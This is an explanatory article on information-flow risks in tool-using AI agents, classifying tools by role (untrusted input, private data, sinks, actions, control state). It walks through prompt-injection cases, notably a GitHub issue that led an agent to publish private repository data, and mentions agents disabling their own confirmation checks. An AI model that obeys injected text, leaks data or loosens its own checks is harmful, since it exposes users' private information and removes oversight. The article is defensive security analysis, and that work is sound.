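# Classifying information-flow risks in tool-using AI agents by the role of each component

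## How information moves through a tool-using agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, a system trained to continue text, to choose its next action towards a goal that a person has set. It acts through tools, which are functions that read a web page, open a file, run a command or send a message. Coding assistants that edit and test software on a developer's machine are a familiar example.

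A tool-using agent can do harm even when each of its actions is within its permissions. For example, it may read a stranger's message, open a private file, and then publish what it found there. Security engineers treat this as a problem of information flow, the movement of information from one part of a system to another. A component is any part that information passes through, such as a model, a tool, a memory store, a configuration file, a person or another agent. One can sort components by whether they bring in text from strangers, expose private data, send data out, carry out actions, or store the agent's own instructions and permissions. In present-day agents, most information that moves between components passes through the text that the model reads.

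### The agent loop

The model's context is the text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles this text. According to Anthropic, the harness in the coding agent Claude Code supplies file access, command execution, permission checks, memory loading and the loop that chains actions together.

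OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* sets out the cycle for another coding agent, Codex. In outline:

1. The user makes a request, for example to look through the open bug reports of a project, and the harness adds it to the context.
2. The harness sends the context to the model.
3. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to pass to it.
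4. If the model has requested a call, the harness carries it out.
5. The harness appends the tool's output to the context.
6. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, which chooses again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer for the user and no further call.

The model only produces text. The harness acts on that text by opening files and network connections, so a program can inspect a call between steps 3 and 4 and refuse it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) places security enforcement here, at the "action boundary", its term for the interfaces through which an agent reaches files, commands, networks and stored state.

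The problems start at step 5, because whatever a tool returns stays in the context unless the harness trims it, and can influence every later choice. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, as OpenAI notes, so a web page it read at the second call may still affect its decisions at the fortieth.

Memory can carry information from one session to the next. Claude Code saves notes for itself as it works, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever comes first, load at the start of each session. A sentence that gets into that part of the file will therefore be in the next session's context. Stored information that governs later behaviour is called control state, a term that also covers settings, permissions and policies.

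### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application with an outside service. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for these connections (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). When the MCP project released the current version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

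In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application the user runs, and it contains a separate client for each server. According to MCP's *Tools* (2026), the client asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result. For a weather tool, the call might carry the argument "New York" and the result might be a line of text with the temperature. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but does not require applications to ask for approval.

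Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host, so material from all the servers meets in the host's context. The protocol relies on this shared context for ordinary work. For example, a shopping server can keep track of a basket by returning an identifier as a plain string, which the model copies into its next call. The model can also copy a sentence from a private document into a public message in the same way.

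### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nothing in that operation separates a command from material the model should merely process. *ASIDE* (2025) notes that an ordinary model gives instructions and data the same embedding, the numerical form in which a token enters the network, and proposes a modified architecture that separates instructions from data. Developers mark the parts of a context with role tags, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker largely by how a text sounds.

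In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in content that the model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need access to the system itself, only to untrusted content that the agent will fetch. Untrusted content is text or data that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's screening system and a CV with a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. Security writers call this form indirect prompt injection.

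Older systems had comparable faults, and engineers repaired some of them thoroughly. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how callers could manipulate the telephone network by whistling until a redesign in the 1980s moved control commands to a separate channel. SQL databases are a closer parallel, because a programmer can pass a visitor's text as a parameter, which the database engine will never interpret as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent repair exists for language models, and may never exist, because a model has no inherent category of "instruction" to protect.

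Agents also pose a difficulty that the telephone company did not face, because users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working, such as a software package's installation guide. A rule to ignore every instruction in fetched text would stop the attack, but it would also keep the agent from doing much of its work.

How often injections succeed depends on the model and the attacker's persistence. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. The same article reproduces a 2025 email, disguised as routine correspondence about a restructuring, that worked in half of the tests. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which human testers routinely reached a 100 per cent success rate against models with near-perfect safety scores. Designers therefore have reason to plan for injections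 that succeed. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or at an attacker's prompting.

### Sources, sinks and two kinds of protection

OpenAI borrows the terms "source" and "sink" from conventional software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Slightly wider definitions are more useful for tracing private data as well as attacks. A source is then any component through which information enters the agent's context, such as a confidential file or a stranger's web page. A sink is any component where information from the agent has an effect, such as sending a message or running a command.

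The risks between the two ends depend on which property of the information needs protection. Confidentiality concerns who may read the information, and integrity, as used here, concerns how far its origin deserves trust. A company's unreleased sales figures need confidentiality. A stranger's bug report can be public, but its integrity is low, so it should not determine what the agent does. Engineers can record both properties in labels that travel with the data.

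An agent can breach confidentiality without any attacker being involved. Microsoft describes a user who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. An agent that reads both messages may leak the figures to Marco while trying to write him a helpful reply.

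### A coding agent with five tools

One example is a coding agent that works for a developer on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and may be public or private. On a public repository, outsiders can open issues, which are posts that report a bug or ask for a feature. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What it brings into the context | What it does outside the context |
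|---|---|---|
| Read public issues | Text that any GitHub user can write | Nothing beyond the request |
| Read a private repository | Files that the developer has not published | Nothing beyond the request |
| Post a public comment | A confirmation | Publishes text to everyone |
| Run shell commands | The command's output | Can change files, start programs and open network connections |
| Edit its own settings | A confirmation | Changes the instructions and permissions of later work |

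In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, of the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrated an attack on an agent with similar tools (Invariant Labs, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). They set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. They then opened an issue on the game, in which they called the project amazing, said its author deserved wider recognition, and suggested fixing this by reading the README, or introductory file, of all the author's repositories and writing something about them (the software developer Simon Willison reproduces the wording in *GitHub MCP Exploited*). The user only had to ask the agent, which ran on the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

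The agent read the issue, pulled material from the private repositories into its context, and published it in a pull request, a proposed change to the game's code that anyone could read. The leak included the name of a private project, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America. Microsoft's version of the attack uses a public comment instead of a pull request and fits the five tools directly.

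Suppose the harness checks, for each call, whether the user may use that tool on that repository. All three calls pass. The first reads public issues, as the user asked. The second reads the user's private repository through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The third posts a comment on the user's own public project, which the user may do at any time. The third call is harmful because its text came from the private repository and a stranger's issue prompted the agent to send it, but neither fact appears in the call's name, arguments or permissions.

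A more elaborate check on single calls helps only a little. GitHub (2025) later began to scan tool calls on public repositories for credentials such as access tokens. This closes one common route, but such a scanner would not detect a salary or a travel plan. A user who read the comment before it went out might well have stopped it, since they would recognise their own salary. Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

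Patching the server would not have helped either, because the attack did not exploit a bug in it. The researchers proposed a rule that compares each call with earlier ones and limits an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have blocked the second call, but it would also block legitimate work that spans repositories, so how disruptive it is depends on what the developer uses the agent for.

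In a March post on tool annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) likewise attribute the risk to the session as a whole, and cite Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In their example, whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can use. Invariant Labs (2025) concludes that a security review must consider every possible combination of tools. Five tools give 31 combinations, not counting the orders in which an agent might call them. An attacker could also use the same issue for something other than a leak, such as asking the agent to run a shell command or to edit its settings so that it no longer asks for confirmation.

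*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark on which researchers compare many defences against such attacks. It pairs 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. These measure both whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker succeeds. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls AgentDojo the most prevalent benchmark but counts only 6 of its 97 tasks as requiring the agent to replan in response to what it finds, so a defence can score well there by holding the agent to its initial plan.

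## Roles that components play in information flow

The three tools in the attack on the Pacman repository each played a different role. A component's role is what it does to information in a given workflow. The five roles that matter for security are bringing in untrusted content, exposing private data, sending data out, carrying out actions, and storing control state.

A role is a relation between a component and particular information, so the component's name or type doesn't settle it. A tool that opens files exposes private data when it opens a salary list, but not when it opens a manual that is already on the web. To assign a role, one has to find out who could have written the information, who may read it and where it will go next. (The word has other meanings in computing. Role tags in a model's context mark who is speaking, and in access control a role is a bundle of permissions, such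 as an administrator's.)

A component's role can also change over time. A coding agent's memory file is a sink in the session that writes to it and a source in the next session.

### Attack lists and capability lists

Most security checklists sort risks by the type of attack or failure. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, released one for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) present its ten headings in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, including agent goal hijack, tool misuse, memory and context poisoning, and rogue agents. They illustrate goal hijack with EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. They put the GitHub MCP exploit under supply-chain vulnerabilities, although the attackers had not tampered with the server. The two incidents appear under different headings even though,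 in both, untrusted text led an agent to send private data out. Such a list helps an investigator recognise how an attacker got in, but it is less useful for working out whether a particular set of tools could leak data.

Another approach starts from what the agent can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. ARC covers an agent's components (here only the model, tools, instructions and memory), the design of the whole system, and the agent's capabilities (the actions it can take on its own, such as running code or making payments). Each entry in its risk register links one of these elements to a failure mode and a resulting hazard. For example, a malicious website may inject instructions through the "Internet & Search Access" capability.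 The December 2025 version contains 46 risks and 108 controls, according to LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*.

Khoo and colleagues argue against writing controls for individual tools. Several competing search products do the same job, and GitHub's MCP server alone supports many different actions, so rules for each tool would soon be inconsistent and out of date. This is also a reason to write controls for roles, since one rule about untrusted content can cover every search product.

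However, components with the same capability can have different roles. ARC's "File & Data Management" capability covers reading both a confidential payroll and a public manual, which an information-flow policy has to treat differently. ARC also covers harms that roles do not describe, such as hateful output or an agent that overwhelms a database with repeated queries.

### Three published schemes

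Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* accompanies the company's scanner for MCP tools, mcp-scan, and defines four roles:

- An untrusted content tool is one whose output could be malicious, for example because it fetches a web page that someone else set up.
- A private data tool exposes private data to the agent, for example by reading a file on the user's machine.
- A public sink tool lets the agent send information back to an attacker.
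- A destructive tool has irreversible effects that can do damage, such as deleting a file or sending money.

"Public" has a broad meaning here. A private message to an arbitrary phone number counts, because the attacker may own the phone.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses three roles that correspond closely to the first three on this list. An external ingestion tool fetches text from sources an attacker may control. A privacy access tool reads sensitive data that is local or specific to the user. A network access tool can send or publish arbitrary text to an external destination. The paper concentrates on privacy leaks, so it has no counterpart to the destructive tool.

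MCP has its own vocabulary of annotations, optional fields in which a server's developer describes each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines them as follows:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Meaning when false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool only reads and changes nothing | The tool can modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes can be destructive | The tool only makes additions | True |
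| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, such as the agent's memory | True |

The destructive hint matters only for tools that modify something. A fourth annotation, idempotentHint, indicates whether repeating a call has any further effect, and is mostly irrelevant to information flow.

These hints mostly help an application decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and they fit the roles only loosely. The open-world hint covers both bringing in untrusted content and sending data out. A tool correctly marked read-only can still leak data, as when a web search transmits its query. Microsoft therefore suggests allowing a tool that is both read-only and open-world only if all its arguments are public. There is no hint for private data, so Microsoft suggests treating the results of any tool that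 requires authentication as private.

| Role | Invariant Labs | Zhao and colleagues | MCP annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings in untrusted content | Untrusted content tool | External ingestion tool | Possible if openWorldHint is true |
| Exposes private data | Private data tool | Privacy access tool | None |
| Sends data out | Public sink tool | Network access tool | Possible if openWorldHint is true |
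| Carries out actions | Destructive tool, if irreversible | None | readOnlyHint is false |
| Stores control state | None | None | None |

None of the three schemes has a separate role for control state. If an agent turns off its own confirmation prompts, the change is reversible and sends nothing out, so the tool it used may not count as either a destructive tool or a public sink. MCP's hints would class the change with any other file edit. A separate role is worthwhile because such a change can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

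Contributors to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have proposed ways to fill some of the gaps. In March 2026 the MCP project listed five open proposals, including a "secretHint", an "unsafeOutputHint" and a set of trust and sensitivity annotations from GitHub and OpenAI. The project's charter for the interest group that reviews them lists six and mentions the possibility of annotating individual tool responses.

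### How common the roles are

Zhao and colleagues used their three roles to survey public MCP servers. They collected 1,360 servers from two hosting platforms and one open-source list, keeping only those that a user can start directly with a standard package runner. The servers offered 12,230 tools, which the researchers examined in two stages.

1. A client program connected to each server and recorded every tool's name, description and input schema. A language model read all of a server's tools together and assigned roles to them. Three reviewers checked the assignments and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools.
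2. The researchers ran the flagged tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using a script that typed a request for each suspected role. Where possible they planted marked text and fake secrets, so that a successful read or transmission would be visible in the chat log. A language model judged the logs, and three reviewers checked its judgements.

The second stage confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7 per cent of the total. They belonged to 370 servers, or 27.2 per cent.

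| Role | Tools with the role | Tools with only this role | Servers with the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | 487 | 472 | 128 |
| Privacy access | 406 | 391 | 155 |
| Network access | 190 | 180 | 96 |

Nineteen tools had more than one role, and two had all three. Two servers also covered all three roles. The paper's breakdown of servers by combination of roles adds up to 368 instead of 370, so the server figures contain a small error somewhere.

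The researchers measured the language model's accuracy by comparing the roles it assigned with the reviewers' decisions. In the first stage, 85.5 per cent of the roles it assigned were correct, and it found 98.0 per cent of the roles that the reviewers recognised. In the second stage, these figures were 95.1 and 98.8 per cent. Agreement among the reviewers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the reviewers worked from the model's summary and reasoning, with the original description for reference. After reading a plausible argument that a tool was harmless, they may not have looked for roles that the model missed, so the model probably found a smaller share of the roles than these figures suggest.

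The 8.7 per cent is best read as the share of tools that the researchers could get working in a risky role. About 30 per cent of the servers required account tokens that were hard to obtain, for instance because registration required a credit card. Others depended on complicated software or didn't run reliably. The 4,604 tools that dropped out between the stages may therefore include many that have one of the roles.

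Some of the assignments also look doubtful. The paper's table of the servers with the most risky tools lists a server for the discussion site Hacker News as having nine network access tools and no ingestion tools, but the text uses the same server as an example of a high density of ingestion tools.

To test whether tools with these roles could be used in a real attack, the researchers built ten chains containing one tool for each role. They planted malicious instructions where the ingestion tool would find them and set Cursor to run without confirmation. Data leaked in 36 of 100 attempts, and nine of the ten chains leaked at least once. The chain that never leaked ended in a tool that creates folders in a catalogue of music recordings, an unusual step for an agent that has just looked up a work plan. Results also depended heavily on the model. In a further test with one chain and five applications,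 GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most.

### Tools with several roles

A tool that reads a mailbox is both a private data tool and an untrusted content tool, because an incoming message is usually both private correspondence and text that somebody else wrote. If the tool can also send messages, it is a public sink too. Invariant Labs explicitly allows for a single tool to have all three roles.

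The danger remains when such a tool is split into three. One of the ten chains, which succeeded in three of ten attempts, ran entirely within a server for Microsoft 365. One tool opened the attacker's email, another listed earlier messages and a third sent them out. Zhao and colleagues classify the tool that opens a message as ingestion and the tool that lists messages as privacy access, although both read the same mailbox. They found only eleven tools with both roles, even though their survey included 54 communication and email servers. That is surprisingly few, and it suggests that they often classified a tool only by its most obvious role.

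The role of some tools depends on the arguments of each call. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a tool called execute-command. With one command it downloads a page containing an attacker's instructions, with another it prints a configuration file full of access keys, and with a third it uploads the keys to the attacker's website. The tool's name, description and annotations are the same each time.

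A request for a web page has two roles. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which analyses the source code of MCP servers, treats the request as a sink because the caller can choose its address, and the response as a source. Snyk, the security company that now maintains mcp-scan's successor, counts a tool for making web requests as a public sink because the address can carry stolen data in its parameters.

A label assigned to a tool before it runs must therefore include every role that some argument could give the tool. For a shell, that means all five roles. This label is correct, but it doesn't distinguish harmless commands from dangerous ones, so a system that permits only some commands has to examine each call.

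### Labels on tools and labels on data

Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, ran into a similar difficulty with SAMOS, a gateway that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and checks every call. In SAMOS, a developer or administrator gives each tool two confidentiality labels, one for what it reads and one for what it writes, each either high or low. Further annotations can restrict a tool's access to network addresses, files, environment variables, programs and software libraries. The gateway also tracks the session's confidentiality level and updates it as tools run.

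Ntousakis applied the design to the GitHub attack. Reading public issues gives the session a low level. When the injected instructions lead the agent to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the read because its confidentiality is too high for the session. This prevents the leak, but it would also prevent an agent from consulting private code after reading a public issue, even if the agent never published anything.

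GitHub's tool for reading files, get_file_contents, works on both public and private repositories, so no single label suits it. Ntousakis considers having the tool return a label with each result, or having its developer replace it with two tools, get_public_file and get_private_file. Separate tools make the policy easier to analyse in advance, but the model then has to choose the right one.

GitHub's server can now label its results. According to Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the feature, the server labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted". The label depends on the repository the tool read, which solves the get_file_contents problem. The labels are still approximate, because a private repository can contain a customer's bug report or code copied from elsewhere, which would be labeled "trusted".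 Labels can also be more specific, as in Microsoft's email example, where each message's label lists the people who may read it.

Ntousakis argues for labelling tools because labelling every piece of data is hard at scale. Microsoft's own experimental gateway is evidence of this, since for each tool on a new server someone has to specify the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. SAMOS takes less work per tool, but people still have to do it by hand, which Ntousakis calls its main limitation. A label on the tool is enough when everything it handles has the same sensitivity and origin, but the contents of a file reader or mailbox vary, so its results need their own labels.

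### Servers that mislabel themselves

Annotations come from the server's developer, who may be mistaken or dishonest. In an example from the Model Context Protocol, a server marks a tool as read-only but deletes the user's files anyway. The protocol's specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When contributors first debated the idea, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what an application could do with a flag it cannot trust. One answer is to heed any server's warning that a tool is destructive, but never skip a check because a tool is marked safe. The warnings are useful even from untrusted servers because a dishonest developer has little reason to exaggerate the danger.

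Tool descriptions are often inaccurate even without an attacker. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35 per cent, had at least one tool whose description misrepresented its code. The paper suggests that developers repeat errors across a server's tools by reusing habits and templates. These inaccuracies weaken any classification that relies on descriptions. Snyk uses AI classifiers to label tools as destructive, sensitive or public, and says its current scanner works from tools' names and descriptions. Running the tools, as Zhao and colleagues did, gives better evidence, but checking the results took their reviewers 143 hours.

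Many developers provide no annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found that 58.8 per cent of their 2,766 tools had none. Each server annotated either all its tools or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined the 98,291 tools on reachable remote servers in the official registry in July 2026. It found that 65.8 per cent of the tools had a destructive hint, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9 per cent of all the tools had a destructive hint that applied. A single publisher with a large share of the tools may partly explain the higher coverage in this larger set.

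A missing annotation is safe in principle, because MCP's defaults treat the tool as destructive and open to the outside world. But *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that an annotation protects the user only if the application asks for confirmation because of it. According to Model Context Protocol, applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. An application that followed them strictly might ask for confirmation at more than half the tools in the random sample, and many users would then choose "Always Allow".

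### Roles of the five tools

In the coding agent with five tools, the roles are as follows.

| Tool | Roles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read public issues | Brings in untrusted content | Any GitHub user can write an issue |
| Read a private repository | Exposes private data; may bring in untrusted content | The files are unpublished, but some may contain outsiders' text |
| Post a public comment | Sends data out; carries out an action | Anyone can read the comment, which appears under the developer's name |
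| Run shell commands | Any of the five, depending on the command | A command can download a page, read a file, upload it, delete it or change the agent's settings |
| Edit its own settings | Stores control state | The new settings govern later work |

The shell overlaps with every other tool in the table. If the developer removed the comment tool, an agent with a shell and an open network connection could still send data out. Removing the settings tool would not protect a settings file that a shell command can overwrite. Removing a tool therefore helps only if no remaining tool can play the same role.

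## Forbidden paths and the three classes of risk

A role describes one component, but the leak in the Pacman attack depended on a route through several: private files, the model's context and a public pull request. A forbidden path is a route from a source to a sink that the security policy disallows unless a stated check intervenes. To define one, a developer specifies:

- the source condition, meaning what is true of the information when it enters, for example that only the developer may read it or that a stranger could have written it;
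- the sink, including who receives the information there or what changes as a result;
- the checks that make the path acceptable.

For the coding agent with five tools, a short policy might contain three such rules.

| Source condition | Sink | Check that makes the path acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished text from a private repository | Public comment | The developer approves the exact text |
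| Text that an outsider could have written | Shell command | The command runs in an isolated environment without network access or the developer's files |
| Anything except the developer's own instruction | The agent's settings | None |

Each check has to suit the rule it enforces. For example, GitHub's credential scanner is too narrow to protect everything in a private repository, and a confirmation prompt that shows only the tool's name doesn't give the developer enough information to judge the call.

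A path can run through many steps. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three agents in one company. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the result in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. None of the agents is malicious and each step is ordinary, but payroll information still reaches an outsider. A rule that payroll data may not reach customers covers this case no matter how many agents handle the data in between.

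In that example, the figures themselves move from one component to another, but in other cases one component only influences what another does. For instance, a stranger's issue can lead an agent to run a command that may contain none of the issue's text.

### Three classes by destination

Forbidden paths fall into three classes according to where they end:

- **Exfiltration:** private information reaches a recipient who is not allowed to have it.
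- **Unsafe execution:** untrusted information determines whether the agent takes a consequential action, such as deleting a file or making a payment, or with what arguments.
- **Loss of control:** unauthorised information changes control state or the mechanisms that limit the agent.

This grouping organizes published schemes, and no standard prescribes it. "Loss of control" has a narrower meaning here than in debates about AI systems escaping human oversight altogether.

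Exfiltration is a failure of confidentiality and can happen without an attacker, as when Microsoft's email agent leaks the sales figures to Marco. Unsafe execution and loss of control are both failures of integrity, and loss of control caused by a stranger's text could be classed as unsafe execution. Loss of control deserves its own class because the change outlasts the task and can remove the checks on other paths. If text in an issue leads the coding agent to turn off confirmation prompts, the agent can then also post public comments without the developer's approval. "Unauthorised" is also broader than "untrusted", because an agent that edits its own permissions to get past an obstacle makes an unauthorised change with no outsider involved.

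One incident can involve several forbidden paths. In the Pacman attack, the private text and the stranger's influence both reached the pull request, and blocking either path would have prevented the leak.

### How published schemes fit

Invariant Labs defines a "toxic flow" as a threat that arises when an attacker can combine tools that are individually harmless. Its scanner reports two kinds. TF001, the data leak flow, requires an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink tool. TF002, the destructive flow, requires only an untrusted content tool and a destructive tool. Both begin when the agent uses the untrusted content tool for an unrelated task and reads the attacker's instructions.

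Chen and colleagues sort risks by the action an agent is about to take. Their system checks for protected data reaching a restricted sink, agents exceeding their permitted scope, and high-impact actions such as deletions and payments. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) consider a different attacker, one who controls a tool's code. They classify risks by the traditional security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and add a category for unsafe combinations of tools.

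| Published category | Class | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs: data leak (TF001) | Exfiltration | Leaves out leaks that happen without untrusted content |
| Invariant Labs: destructive (TF002) | Unsafe execution | Leaves out harmful actions that someone could reverse |
| Chen and colleagues: source–sink propagation | Exfiltration | Little; it includes leaks without an attacker |
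| Chen and colleagues: scope or authority violation | Any | Concerns missing permission, whatever information led to the action |
| Chen and colleagues: high-impact action | Mostly unsafe execution | Also covers uploads, changes to safety settings, and actions that the user wanted |
| Ravindran and Deochake: confidentiality | Exfiltration | Also covers reading or storing sensitive data that never leaves |
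| Ravindran and Deochake: integrity | Unsafe execution or loss of control | Treats the agent's memory like any other file or database |
| Ravindran and Deochake: availability | Mostly none | A tool can exhaust processor time without any forbidden flow |
| Ravindran and Deochake: composition | Any | Describes how the harm comes about, not where the path ends |

The three classes leave out availability. A tool that uses up a company's computing budget does harm, but tracing information may not reveal it. The classes handle combinations of tools better, because any forbidden path can involve several tools. Ravindran and Deochake observe that network access may be appropriate for a weather query but unsafe once the agent has read sensitive local data. The exfiltration rule makes the same distinction because it depends on what the agent has read.

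Chen and colleagues list changes to safety settings alongside purchases, and Ravindran and Deochake list agent memory alongside databases, so they don't give control state its own category either.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two widely cited rules dispense with tracing paths and look only at which roles an agent combines. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warned users against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) generalised the idea. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

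- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It requires a person's approval or some other reliable means of validation. Both rules rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Models cannot reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should merely process.
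2. Untrusted text in the context can therefore direct any later tool call.
3. Certain combinations of roles are therefore dangerous, whatever task the user sets.
4. Developers and users should therefore remove at least one role from each such combination.

### How well models resist injection

The first premise was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Willison wrote then that if a web page told an agent to email out private data, there was "a very good chance" it would. Leading models now resist most such attempts. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to try to extract a file of secrets by emailing an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. People sent more than 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked. However, the attackers had little feedback because the assistant had instructions not to reply. After about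 500 emails, the assistant also noted in its memory that it was probably in a security exercise.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took that action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since real attackers seldom know so much about their target.

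In September 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a fixed set of attacks drawn from such competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 1.0 per cent. For the strongest model from another company, the chance within 15 attempts was 9.2 per cent, and for most others it was between 24 and 53 per cent.

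The same document describes an automated attacker that refines its injections by training on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. With 200 attempts at each scenario and no extra safeguards, it succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1. Against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, an older version of the attacker succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts and the newer version in 90.93 per cent. Anthropic calls the set-up highly permissive because real attackers cannot usually practise on their target.

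All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1, the newest model, came from requests that a safety filter had diverted to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself may therefore be much harder to attack, although the filter may also have diverted the more dangerous requests. Either way, users get the combination of the two models.

Some attacks also succeeded in other tests. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, attacks compromised 19.6 per cent of runs on average. They compromised GPT-5 three times as often as the smaller GPT-5-Nano. OpenAI reports 97.13 per cent robustness against indirect injection for its GPT-6 Sol, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

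These results weaken the claim that injection is easy, but the premise only requires that resistance be unreliable. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, that email would compromise one agent on average. Defences can also fail once attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, summarised by Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90 per cent. Most of the 12 defences had originally reported rates near zero.

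The best result so far comes from a model with external checks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* refers to a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 had two external checks in that test, one that inspected incoming text for injections and one that blocked dangerous tool calls. Without them, and with extended reasoning on, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. The result is good evidence for putting checks on the path, but it does not show that a model can do without them.

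### Whether injected text can direct any call

The second premise is true of the plain agent loop, in which the harness carries out whatever the model requests, but a developer can build the harness differently. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism, for example, is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to transmit information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. Even if an injection controls what the model requests, it no longer controls whether the harness carries out the request.

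Willison accepts that developers can use designs of this kind, and cites two papers that propose them. His warning about the trifecta is for people who assemble their own agents from other companies' tools. They cannot redesign the harness, so their main control is the choice of tools.

Blocking calls that look out of place stops only some attacks, because an attacker may want a call that looks normal. In one of the competition's scenarios, a marketing email instructs an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The call looks normal because sorting email is the assistant's job, but the user misses the deadline.

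### Untrusted input and the power to change state

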